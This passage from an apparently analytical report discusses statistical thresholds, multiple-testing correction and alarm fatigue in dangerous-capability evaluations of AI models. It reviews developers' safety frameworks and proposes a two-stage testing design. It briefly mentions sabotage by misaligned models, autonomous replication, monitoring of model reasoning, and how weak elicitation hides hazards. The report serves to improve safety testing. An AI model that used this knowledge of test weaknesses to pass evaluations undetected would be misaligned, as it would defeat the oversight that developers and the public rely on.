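1. Missing a hazard can cost far more than raising a false alarm.
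2. Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms at the price of more missed hazards.
3. Strict correction is therefore the wrong default for signs of danger.

They want researchers to worry more about missing a real effect than about a false positive, which is the usual main worry in behavioural science. They therefore ask for 95% power, lenient correction with the raw P values reported alongside, and equivalence tests for non-significant results.

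With an alpha of 0.05, a power target of 95% gives each error a 5% chance, so the design treats the two alike but doesn't reverse their usual priority. This is a large change from the usual 20% chance of a miss, but a strict correction can undo it. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the power of each test from 95% to 69%, which again makes a miss much more likely than a false alarm.

### Whether a missed hazard costs more

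The environmental economist Talbot Page made the same argument about toxic chemicals in 1978. Many such chemicals offer modest benefits and carry some chance of catastrophe. A regulator therefore does more harm by wrongly deciding that a chemical is safe than by wrongly deciding that it is dangerous, because the first mistake allows a catastrophe and the second loses only the modest benefits.

Page didn't conclude that regulators should ignore false alarms. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Page wanted them to minimise the expected cost of both errors, which requires the cost and the probability of each. Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real, $M$ the cost of missing it and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Treating the chemical as hazardous is the cheaper choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

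$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act whenever the probability of harm is above about 1%. Page therefore proposed that regulators should be able to act on "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety, without having to show that harm is more likely than not. The rule suits products that people can easily give up or replace, such as food colourings and the fluorocarbon propellants in spray cans.

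The National Academies chapter lists three conditions under which this kind of caution protects people. Misses must be much worse than false alarms, the response must not use up resources needed elsewhere, and removing the suspect product must not create significant new risks. Caution about an AI model may fail all three. A model that helps someone produce a pandemic virus clearly meets the first condition, but one that slightly improves fraudulent emails may not. A safety team that investigates false alarms has less time for real ones. And a model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so holding it back can leave flaws unrepaired.

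The right standard of proof depends largely on what the developer does after an alarm. Repeating a test takes few resources, so Page's low standard is reasonable for it. Withholding a widely useful model for a year deprives people of far more than giving up a food colouring does, so the same 1% chance of harm may not justify it.

The chapter also objects that regulators usually set an exposure limit rather than choose between banning a product and ignoring it. A slightly wrong limit does little damage, because lower control costs offset most of the extra harm, or reduced harm offsets most of the extra control costs. The chapter adds that this reasoning may not apply to risks from biotechnology or climate change. It doesn't apply to every AI decision either. A developer can adjust a filter that turns out to be too weak, but can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

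### What correction trades away

The second premise holds only if the amount of data is fixed and the null hypothesis is that the model is safe. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, correction reduces missed hazards instead, as earlier examples showed.

Environmentalists have often asked regulators to raise alpha so that fewer hazards go undetected. In *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, Adelman accepts that this can be reasonable, since the conventional levels are arbitrary. But he warns that alpha is how often a test errs when the null hypothesis is true, not a standard of proof, so raising it doesn't move the burden of proof onto the company. He recommends an equivalence test, which starts by assuming harm. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for both lenient correction and equivalence tests. They need both because leniency helps to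 find hazards, but only an equivalence test can support a claim that a hazard is absent.

Researchers sometimes correct for multiple testing in one part of a study but not in another. *Drug-target Mendelian randomization analysis supports lowering plasma ANGPTL3, ANGPTL4, and APOC3 levels* used genetic data to assess whether drugs against certain proteins would prevent heart disease. The researchers corrected for 40 comparisons when testing for benefits. They did not correct when checking whether targeting one of the proteins might cause swollen lymph nodes, because they considered finding a possible safety problem more important than strictly controlling false positives.

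### The best threshold when each alarm has its own response

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what an alarm triggers. Suppose a cyber alarm triggers only cyber safeguards and a chemistry alarm only chemistry safeguards. Each wrong decision then causes a separate loss, and the total loss is their sum. *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* describes the standard version of this additive loss, which assigns 1 to each false positive and some other amount to each miss.

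For hazard $i$, let $\pi_i$ be its probability before testing, and let $M_i$ and $F_i$ be the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Let $\Lambda_i$ be the likelihood ratio of the test result, here comparing a model that has the hazard with one that lacks it. The odds after the test are then $\Lambda_i\,\pi_i/(1-\pi_i)$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when these odds exceed $F_i/M_i$, so the developer should raise it when

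$$\Lambda_i > \frac{F_i}{M_i}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$$

Because the losses add, the developer minimises the total by minimising each term separately, so the rule does not depend on the number of tests. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* gives the airport metal detector as an example of a test for which correction would be counterproductive. If each alarm leads to a search of one passenger, the losses add here too, and the airport has no reason to make the detector less sensitive on a busy day.

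The table applies the rule to the standardised test from earlier in the report, which has 80% power at an alpha of 0.05.

| Probability of the hazard before testing | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best alpha | Chance of missing the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0.28 | 3% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.066 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.015 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.001 | 73% |

The best alpha varies almost 300-fold across these rows. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) cites similar results: very small alphas are best when real effects are rare and false positives are very harmful, and larger ones are best in the opposite case. Because researchers seldom know well how harmful each kind of error is, the paper proposes testing at several alpha levels at once and reporting the result at each.

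We can also start from a chosen alpha and calculate how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify it. For a hazard with a 5% prior probability, an alpha of 0.05 is best if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Correcting for 20 tests makes sense only if a false alarm is 2.6 times as bad as a miss, and correcting for 100 tests only if it is 8.6 times as bad. Correcting for a longer list of tests therefore reverses which error the developer appears to consider worse, even though the hazard is the same.

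Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, recommend this kind of reverse engineering. They argue that Bonferroni correction is suitable only when everyone affected agrees that real effects are very improbable and that false positives are vastly worse than misses. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) also ties the case for correction to costs, specifically those of running clinical trials. Under one set of assumptions about those costs, separate uncorrected tests are optimal.

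The number of tests can still indicate the prior probability of each hazard. A developer with a short list has probably chosen the most likely hazards, while a developer with a list of 500 has probably added many unlikely ones. Unlikely hazards deserve stricter thresholds, but each would deserve the same threshold even if it were the only one tested.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

In the top row of the table, with an alpha of 0.28, about 85% of alarms would be false. A harmless model would set off almost six alarms on average in a suite of 20 tests. The rule allows this because it is based on the assumption that each false alarm does the same harm, however many there are. That assumption fails if people stop responding to alarms.

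Hospitals provide the best-documented case. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760, including 381,560 audible ones, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

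Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death reported in the press in 2010. The monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduce trust in alarms and lead clinicians to switch them off when they shouldn't.

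Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms do harm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports a 2009 study by the economist Dan Sutter and a colleague, who found more deaths and injuries where recent warnings had more often been false. Raising the false-alarm ratio by one standard deviation increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, which may explain why the false ones had so little effect. Casualty figures are more direct evidence of harm, although places with many false alarms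 may differ in other ways that a statistical model doesn't capture.

A small loss of trust can cancel the benefit of a lenient threshold. At an alpha of 0.28, the test in the table detects 97% of hazards. If staff act on only 80% of alarms, they deal with 78% of hazards, slightly worse than using an alpha of 0.05 and acting on every alarm. Developers have some protection against this because they face a handful of alarms per model, while a nurse may hear hundreds in a day. Developers can also repeat a positive test before telling anyone outside the testing team.

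False alarms also create pressure to raise the threshold. Tornado forecasters can avoid false alarms by warning less often, but they miss more tornadoes. A developer whose tests keep stopping harmless models has a similar reason to raise its thresholds. Zhu found that most changes to the rules in frontier safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, but those counts don't show whether false alarms caused the changes.

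### When one alarm halts the release

Now suppose that the developer postpones the whole release if any test is positive. The number of tests then matters, because each additional test is another chance for a false positive to delay a harmless model. With 20 tests at an alpha of 0.066, the best value in the table's second row, this policy would postpone 75% of harmless models. If each positive result led only to its own safeguard instead, the developer would add an average of 1.3 unnecessary safeguards to each harmless model.

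The developer is now making one decision, and a wrong halt costs the same whether one test or five caused it. Halting is the cheaper choice when

$$P(\text{at least one hazard} \mid \text{all results}) > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

where $F$ is the cost of wrongly halting the release and $M$ the cost of releasing a dangerous model. This probability depends on the whole list, so the number of tests matters again.

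Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that the model has one of the 20 hazards, with each equally likely and no chance of two, and that releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as wrongly halting a harmless one. The likelihood ratio for some hazard being present is the average of the 20 separate ratios, so one striking result counts for only a twentieth as much. With a single test, the developer should halt at a standardised score of 1.50, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.066. With 20 tests, if 19 show the average score of a harmless model, the remaining score has to reach about 2.70. That corresponds to an alpha of 0.0035, close to the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 (0.066 divided by 20).

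But a longer list doesn't always justify a stricter test. If each of the 20 hazards has an independent 5% chance of being present, the model has a 64% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. With the same costs, the developer should halt unless the results bring that probability below 9%. Adding hazards of this kind strengthens the case for halting, even though it increases the number of false alarms. The Bonferroni correction is the same in both situations because it depends only on the number of tests.

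*Non-marginal Decisions* (2013) compares additive loss with the stricter "0-1" loss, which counts a whole set of decisions as wrong if any one of them is wrong. A developer faces roughly this stricter kind of loss if it publishes a list of capabilities and would have to withdraw the entire list over a single mistake.

### Whether the number of tests changes the evidence

How a developer should act on a result depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, but statisticians disagree about whether the number of tests changes what the result is evidence for. *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* (Sjölander and Vansteelandt, 2019) illustrates the dispute with a Swedish study of 277 people. Its researchers tested whether a change in grandparents' food supply early in life affected their grandchildren's deaths from cardiovascular disease, for each of the eight combinations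 of grandparent and sex of grandchild. Only the result for paternal grandmothers and granddaughters was significant (P = 0.04), and the researchers made it the title of their paper.

Error statisticians such as Deborah Mayo, whose view of searching Rubin disputes, judge a claim by how severely it has been tested. A test is severe only if it would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. If food supply had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the researchers would still have had a 28% chance of finding at least one P value of 0.04 or less, and they could have published a similar title, perhaps about grandfathers. The search therefore makes the finding weaker evidence than its P value suggests.

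It is hard to decide which tests a correction should count. A critic of the Swedish study applied a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests, because the researchers had run 16 further tests on smaller groups. Sjölander and Vansteelandt object that anyone could then make a strong main result statistically non-significant by adding enough secondary tests. An error statistician can reply that the count should include only tests that could have produced the published claim, but outsiders may not know which tests those were.

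The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He also argued that researchers who correct miss leads that deserve a second look. Andrew Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction does not assume that every null hypothesis is true, since it limits the chance of a false positive even when some of the effects are real. This answers Rothman's objection about the universal null hypothesis, but not his objection about missed leads.

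Sander Greenland, another epidemiologist, opposes automatic correction but doesn't accept Rothman's rule either. Greenland and Hofman say that never adjusting is unwise when the tests are related, and likely to mislead when researchers are screening many weak possibilities. They prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together. If seven of the eight groups in the Swedish study show little effect, a hierarchical model pulls the eighth estimate towards the others, and does so more strongly if the effects appear similar. In AI testing, a worrying result on one cyber exercise would count for less if the AI model did badly on 19 similar exercises, but poor results in chemistry would make little difference. Someone still has to decide which tests are similar enough to group.

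Bayesians reach a similar position using prior probability. Sjölander and Vansteelandt argue that one result should affect the interpretation of another only if the hypotheses or the data are related. For the Swedish study, they would ask how plausible it is that food supply matters for one combination and for none of the other seven. If the tests are unrelated, the other results are irrelevant, even if the researcher was searching for the best one. They give the example of 20 unrelated and dubious ideas about the causes of cancer. If the evidence makes only "milk causes cancer" probable, the 19 failures don't make it less probable. The low prior probability replaces a correction here, because a dubious idea needs strong evidence to become probable.

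The researcher's reason for stopping doesn't matter to a Bayesian either. Likelihoodists, who measure evidence by likelihood ratios without assigning prior probabilities, agree. Suppose one tester plans ten attempts at the break-in exercise and sees four successes. Another plans to stop at the sixth failure, which happens to come on the tenth attempt, also after four successes. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the first tester's P value is 1.3% and the second's is 0.8%, because a P value also counts more extreme results that didn't occur, and the two plans allow different ones. But the likelihood ratio for a success rate of 50% against one of 10% is about 18 for both, so a Bayesian or likelihoodist treats the two records as the same evidence.

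An error statistician will worry that a tester can keep testing until the likelihood ratio is large. In this example, the ratio equals the e-value from the discussion of optional stopping, so a harmless model with a 10% success rate has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20. The two sides can therefore agree on a rule for simple hypotheses like these, even though they justify it differently. The one in 20 limit no longer holds if the tester leaves out some of the attempts.

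### Reading a result for what it rules out

Mayo also worked on the opposite problem of interpreting results that show no effect. *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985) examines a trial of oral contraceptives in Puerto Rico. From 1961 to 1969, researchers randomly assigned about 10,000 women to the pill or to another method. Nine of the 5,000 women on the pill developed a blood-clotting disease, compared with eight of the 5,000 others. The difference had a significance level of 0.4, and some people cited the trial as evidence that earlier warnings about the pill were mistaken.

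Mayo proposed two rules for judging whether such a result limits the size of a hazard:

- The result is a poor indication that the extra risk is below a given level if a risk at that level would often produce a difference this small.
- The result is a good indication that the extra risk is below that level if a risk at that level would rarely produce a difference this small.

If the pill caused two extra cases per 10,000 women, a difference this small or smaller would occur half the time, so the trial doesn't rule out that risk. It does rule out two extra cases per 1,000, because such a result would then occur only 2% of the time. That is only limited reassurance, because an increase that large would more than double the rate of 1.6 cases per 1,000 among women not on the pill. Mayo estimated that ruling out one extra case per 10,000 would take about a million women in each group.

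By the first rule, finding no hazard after correcting for 20 tests is weak evidence of safety, because the corrected test would miss 63% of the time a hazard that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time.

Mayo compares a test to a bathroom scale that shows only whole pounds. Someone's values may decide whether a gain of half a pound matters to them, but they don't affect whether the scale can detect it. Similarly, a developer and its critics can disagree about how bad a delayed release would be and still agree on which risks a test has ruled out.

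### Where the views agree

These positions all depend on readers seeing every result. An error statistician needs the full list of tests to work out how severely the developer tested a claim. Greenland's models need the unremarkable estimates as much as the striking one. Sjölander and Vansteelandt say their approach doesn't justify publishing only the smallest P value, because the hidden results are usually relevant to it. They make an exception for fully independent tests, which they consider rare in real studies. Rothman objects only to adjusting results, and readers can't follow up a lead that the researcher never published.

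Full reporting protects against analyses that hide danger as well as those that exaggerate it. Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, cites a 2017 study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in children. In one analysis, the rate of autism was 1.59 times as high among exposed children (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.17). After the researchers switched to a different statistical adjustment, the ratio was 1.61 (0.997 to 2.59), which was no longer statistically significant. Greenland calls this "null hacking". Whatever the reasons for the switch, a reader who sees both analyses can tell that the estimate of harm became less precise but did not get smaller.

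*Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) recommends that researchers state their funding, goals and analysis plans before testing begins. Doing so helps to settle which adjustments are appropriate and to resist demands for the wrong ones. A public plan for an uplift study could reveal methods that an attacker might use, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep these plans in access-controlled archives and have independent reviewers check the methods before researchers collect data.

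## Setting thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks settle few of these questions with statistics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe dangerous capability levels in words, run many tests, and leave senior staff to decide whether a model has reached one. The frameworks' wording still affects who has the burden of proof and what they must show.

### What triggers safeguards

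Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds. A model reaches one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their developer's work. Anthropic considers the fourth, on automated research, met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation.

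On paper, the research threshold is an at-least-one rule, because meeting either condition is enough. But no particular test result triggers it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy gives no error rates, sample sizes or rule for combining many tests, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

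The null hypothesis has also changed. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, which in effect made danger the null hypothesis. Under the current policy, a model meets the research threshold only if Anthropic determines that one of the conditions holds, so the default is now that the model has not crossed it. For models that cross a threshold, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't follow. This would put the burden of proof back on the developer, but Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

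OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities, with High and Critical levels for each. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal advisory group then reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it meets either of two conditions, so this definition is also an at-least-one rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the sections on safeguards barely specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so commit OpenAI to little.

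Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls these an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

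Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define risk tiers, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The starting assumption is therefore closer to a null hypothesis that the model is dangerous, but developers set and apply the criteria themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

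| Framework | How the developer decides | Starting assumption about a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and one officer judge all the evidence | Not crossed (for automated research) |
| OpenAI | Leadership judges, with advice from an internal group | Not fixed |
| Google DeepMind | Internal judgement against levels defined in advance | Not fixed |
| EU code | The developer judges against criteria it has set | Risk is unacceptable until the developer finds otherwise |

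None of the four frameworks sets a significance level, makes a single positive test trigger safeguards automatically, or requires every test to be negative. Readers can therefore learn which rule a developer follows only from its decisions about particular models.

### Decisions about particular models

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. At the time, OpenAI had a few days of preliminary test results and expert opinions.

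The developer didn't wait for a firmer answer and acted as if its null hypothesis were that the model was dangerous. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also monitored the model's written reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

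Further testing confirmed the alarm, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, states that Astra meets the Critical threshold. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing and that, in tests led by experts, it broke into a hardened web browser and ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox.

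OpenAI therefore kept precautions in place for about four weeks while it gathered better evidence, and the hazard turned out to be real. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such precautions would prove unnecessary.

In the Claude Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic still placed it below the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches only if it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and deployed the widely available Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

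*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside researchers, agrees with Anthropic's risk determination but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic relied mostly on experts who concluded that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. If those three had only reported whether the model gave dangerous help, and all had said no, the 95% upper limit on the share of such experts who would say yes would be 63%. With ten experts, it would be 26%. Detailed written assessments are more informative than yes-or-no answers, but assessments from three people still can't rule out much.

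The reviewers also suspect weak elicitation in an automated test of RNA design. Anthropic gave the model one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours of expert time, which the reviewers estimate amounted to between two and ten times the resources. No outside body checked the chemical and biological assessment before release, although Anthropic did let outsiders examine a version of the model for other risks.

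The decision affected safeguards less than one might expect, because Anthropic already treats these models as able to help beginners with known weapons and has safeguards against this. Crossing the higher threshold would have required Anthropic to extend protections at least as strong to more uses.

Anthropic used something close to an all-must-pass rule for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. It concluded that Sonnet 5 does not cross the automated research threshold because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The all-must-pass guarantee implies that such a comparison needs no correction for the number of tests, though each difference should be larger than chance would explain. The conclusion also depends on the earlier judgement that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold. If that judgement was wrong, a slightly weaker model could also cross it.

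In its latest ratings, OpenAI treats each kind of hazard separately. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November findings, which put both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra at High for self-improvement. Each rating is a claim about one hazard, so it needs no correction for tests of the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of biological tests for the High and Critical levels. If a model could reach a level by passing any one test in a set, OpenAI would need to correct for the number of tests in that set.

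### Whether developers raised thresholds that models had reached

Zhu's count of weakened commitments doesn't show whether developers had good reasons for the changes. Anthropic publishes more of its reasons than most developers do, so its changes are easier to judge.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a requirement that its tests include a sixfold buffer, which was meant to give warning well before a model reached a threshold. The company explained that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. That is a fair reason not to promise a number, but the change also removed a rule that Anthropic had just failed to meet. In its review from that month, still included in Anthropic (2026), the company admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months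 to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that rushed testing reveals less of what a model can do.

The same update turned a threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help) into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing. Anthropic had come to think that the abilities in the original threshold would not justify stronger safeguards. This reason is sound if the new assessment of the threat is right, because a threshold that triggers unnecessary safeguards produces false alarms.

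The research threshold has changed the most. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The new research threshold required AI to compress two years of progress into one, which is much harder than doing an entry-level researcher's job.

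The old threshold also required Anthropic to explain how it would prevent sabotage by misaligned models, and the current policy addresses this risk under a separate threshold. Anthropic had promised to publish sabotage reports for its most capable models without waiting for them to cross the old threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So it raised the capability threshold but kept the main precaution that came with the old one.

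Anthropic narrowed the threshold twice more. In April, it specified that the pace of progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. On July 8, it added that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wanted the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, but conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

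These changes did not keep the threshold out of reach for long, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

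A measured factor of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of 2 that almost any uncertainty leaves open whether the pace has doubled, whichever null hypothesis is used. Showing that it had not doubled would require an upper confidence limit below 2, and showing that it had would require a lower confidence limit above 2.

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The 2025 version covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, while the current one covers models that can functionally replace scarce experts. Mythos 5 came out after the revision, and Anthropic's finding that it could significantly help well-resourced attackers would have been harder to reconcile with the 2025 wording. This doesn't prove that the model would have crossed the old threshold, which described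 a different kind of attacker.

OpenAI, by contrast, applied its existing Critical threshold when Astra reached it. Its current framework dates from April 2025, more than a year before Astra. When OpenAI rewrote the framework that April, critics worried that the cyber thresholds were too high.

When a developer revises a threshold after seeing results close to it, readers may suspect that the results influenced the revision, even if the new threshold is better. The developer could reduce this suspicion by judging the next model against both versions and publishing both results, so that readers can see whether the revision changed the outcome.

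### How weak tests delay a warning

By the time a test detects that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may have been using the model for months. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) gave an early formal treatment of this problem in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, which models how dangerous AI systems become over time and how well testers track this. In their simulations, poor testing biases estimates of how dangerous the systems are and lengthens the delay between a system crossing a threshold and testers noticing. They trace both problems to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers.

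A simpler calculation shows how much a test's sensitivity matters. Suppose a developer tests every $T$ months, and each round has a probability $s$ of detecting a hazard that is present. If the crossing is equally likely at any time between two rounds, and misses are independent, the average delay before detection is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

| Chance of detecting the hazard in each round | Average delay, testing every 3 months | Average delay, testing every 6 months |
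|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 80% | 2.3 months | 4.5 months |
| 37% | 6.6 months | 13.2 months |

The last row shows the power that a test with 80% power would have after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. An unnecessary correction can therefore delay a warning more than testing half as often would. Newer models are usually more capable, so the hazard may be easier to detect in later rounds, which would shorten the delay. But if poor elicitation hides the hazard, the same tests will probably miss it again.

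Later work has mostly studied one round of testing at a time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's exact tests show how often a single assessment wrongly clears an AI model, and Kaur's likelihood ratios show how much a clean result should reassure us. Someone could put those error rates into a model like Bova, Di Stefano and Han's to estimate the delay for a real set of tests.

Anthropic has acknowledged such a delay. According to Zinner, the company stated in its November 2 filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. This is one reason its policy counts a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". Acting on a forecast shortens the delay, but outsiders find forecasts hard to check. Readers can't tell from this forecast how large the acceleration is supposed to be, how soon it should happen, or which models should cause it.

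### A two-stage design for 20 hazards

A developer can keep false alarms rare without making its first tests insensitive. Suppose it has 20 hazards to test for, each with its own safeguards. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. It registers the hazards, limits, tasks and pass marks before testing starts.
2. It screens for each hazard at an uncorrected alpha of 0.05, under a null of safety.
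3. If a hazard raises an alarm, it applies precautions at once and repeats the test on fresh tasks, again at 0.05.
4. It treats the hazard as confirmed if the repeat is also positive.
5. It certifies the model as safe only if every hazard passes a separate test under a null of danger, and it reports every result.

Groundwater rules similarly combine retesting with a change of null hypothesis. The first stage is sensitive and cheap, and the second corrects most of the first stage's errors.

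Screening a harmless model for 20 hazards raises one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, each harmless capability tests positive twice 0.25% of the time, as calculated earlier. The chance that a second test confirms at least one false alarm is therefore $1-(1-0.0025)^{20}$, or 4.9%.

If each test has 95% power, a real hazard tests positive twice about 90% of the time, so the developer fails to confirm nearly 10% of real hazards. About half of these test negative the first time, and the rest test positive and then negative on the retest. Taking precautions after the first positive therefore covers 95% of real hazards during the retest.

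A single positive result can make a hazard quite likely to be real. Suppose experts give a hazard a 5% chance of being real, and a test detects 95% of real hazards but gives a false alarm 5% of the time. One positive result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and raises the probability to 50%. A positive repeat raises it to 95%, while a negative repeat returns it to 5%. At 50%, the developer should do nothing only if missing a real hazard would be less harmful than taking an unnecessary precaution. For a hazard that starts at one in 1,000, however, even two positive results raise the probability to only 27%, so the developer needs further evidence before adopting expensive permanent safeguards.

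The table compares this design with single-stage alternatives, using the standardised test from earlier but with enough data for 95% power at an alpha of 0.05. The amounts of data are for a harmless model and are given as multiples of the data used in one such test.

| Design | Data needed | Chance of any confirmed false alarm | Chance of failing to confirm a given hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage at 0.05 | 20 | 64% | 5% |
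| One stage at 0.0025 (Bonferroni) | 20 | 4.9% | 31% |
| One stage at 0.0025, with 56% more data per test | 31 | 4.9% | 10% |
| Two stages at 0.05 | 21 | 4.9% | 10% |
| Two stages at 0.05, with twice the data in each retest | 22 | 4.9% | 5% |

A single Bonferroni-corrected stage needs about 50% more data on all 20 hazards to match the two-stage design, which collects extra data only on hazards that trigger an alarm. A harmless model triggers only one alarm on average, so doubling the size of each retest adds little data, and it halves the share of missed hazards.

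The break-in exercise from the start of the report is a small example of this design. A harmless model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a hazardous one in 50%. With 13 attempts and an alarm at four or more successes, the test has a false alarm rate of 3.4% and misses a hazardous model 4.6% of the time. Twenty such exercises take 260 attempts, and if the model is harmless, retesting after each alarm adds about nine more on average. The chance of any confirmed false alarm across the twenty exercises is 2.3%, and the developer fails to confirm 9% of real hazards. A single-stage test with a Bonferroni correction would need six successes to raise an alarm and would miss 29% of real hazards.

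### Certifying safety after an alarm

With 13 attempts, the developer can also reject the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at least half the time if it succeeds three times or fewer. The same result can therefore count towards a safety certificate, as long as the developer fixed both rules beforehand.

If a negative retest were enough to certify a model after an alarm, a hazardous model would have two chances to pass. It would pass the first test 4.6% of the time, and fail the first but pass the retest another 4.4% of the time, for a total of 9%. A negative retest should therefore cancel the alarm but not certify the model.

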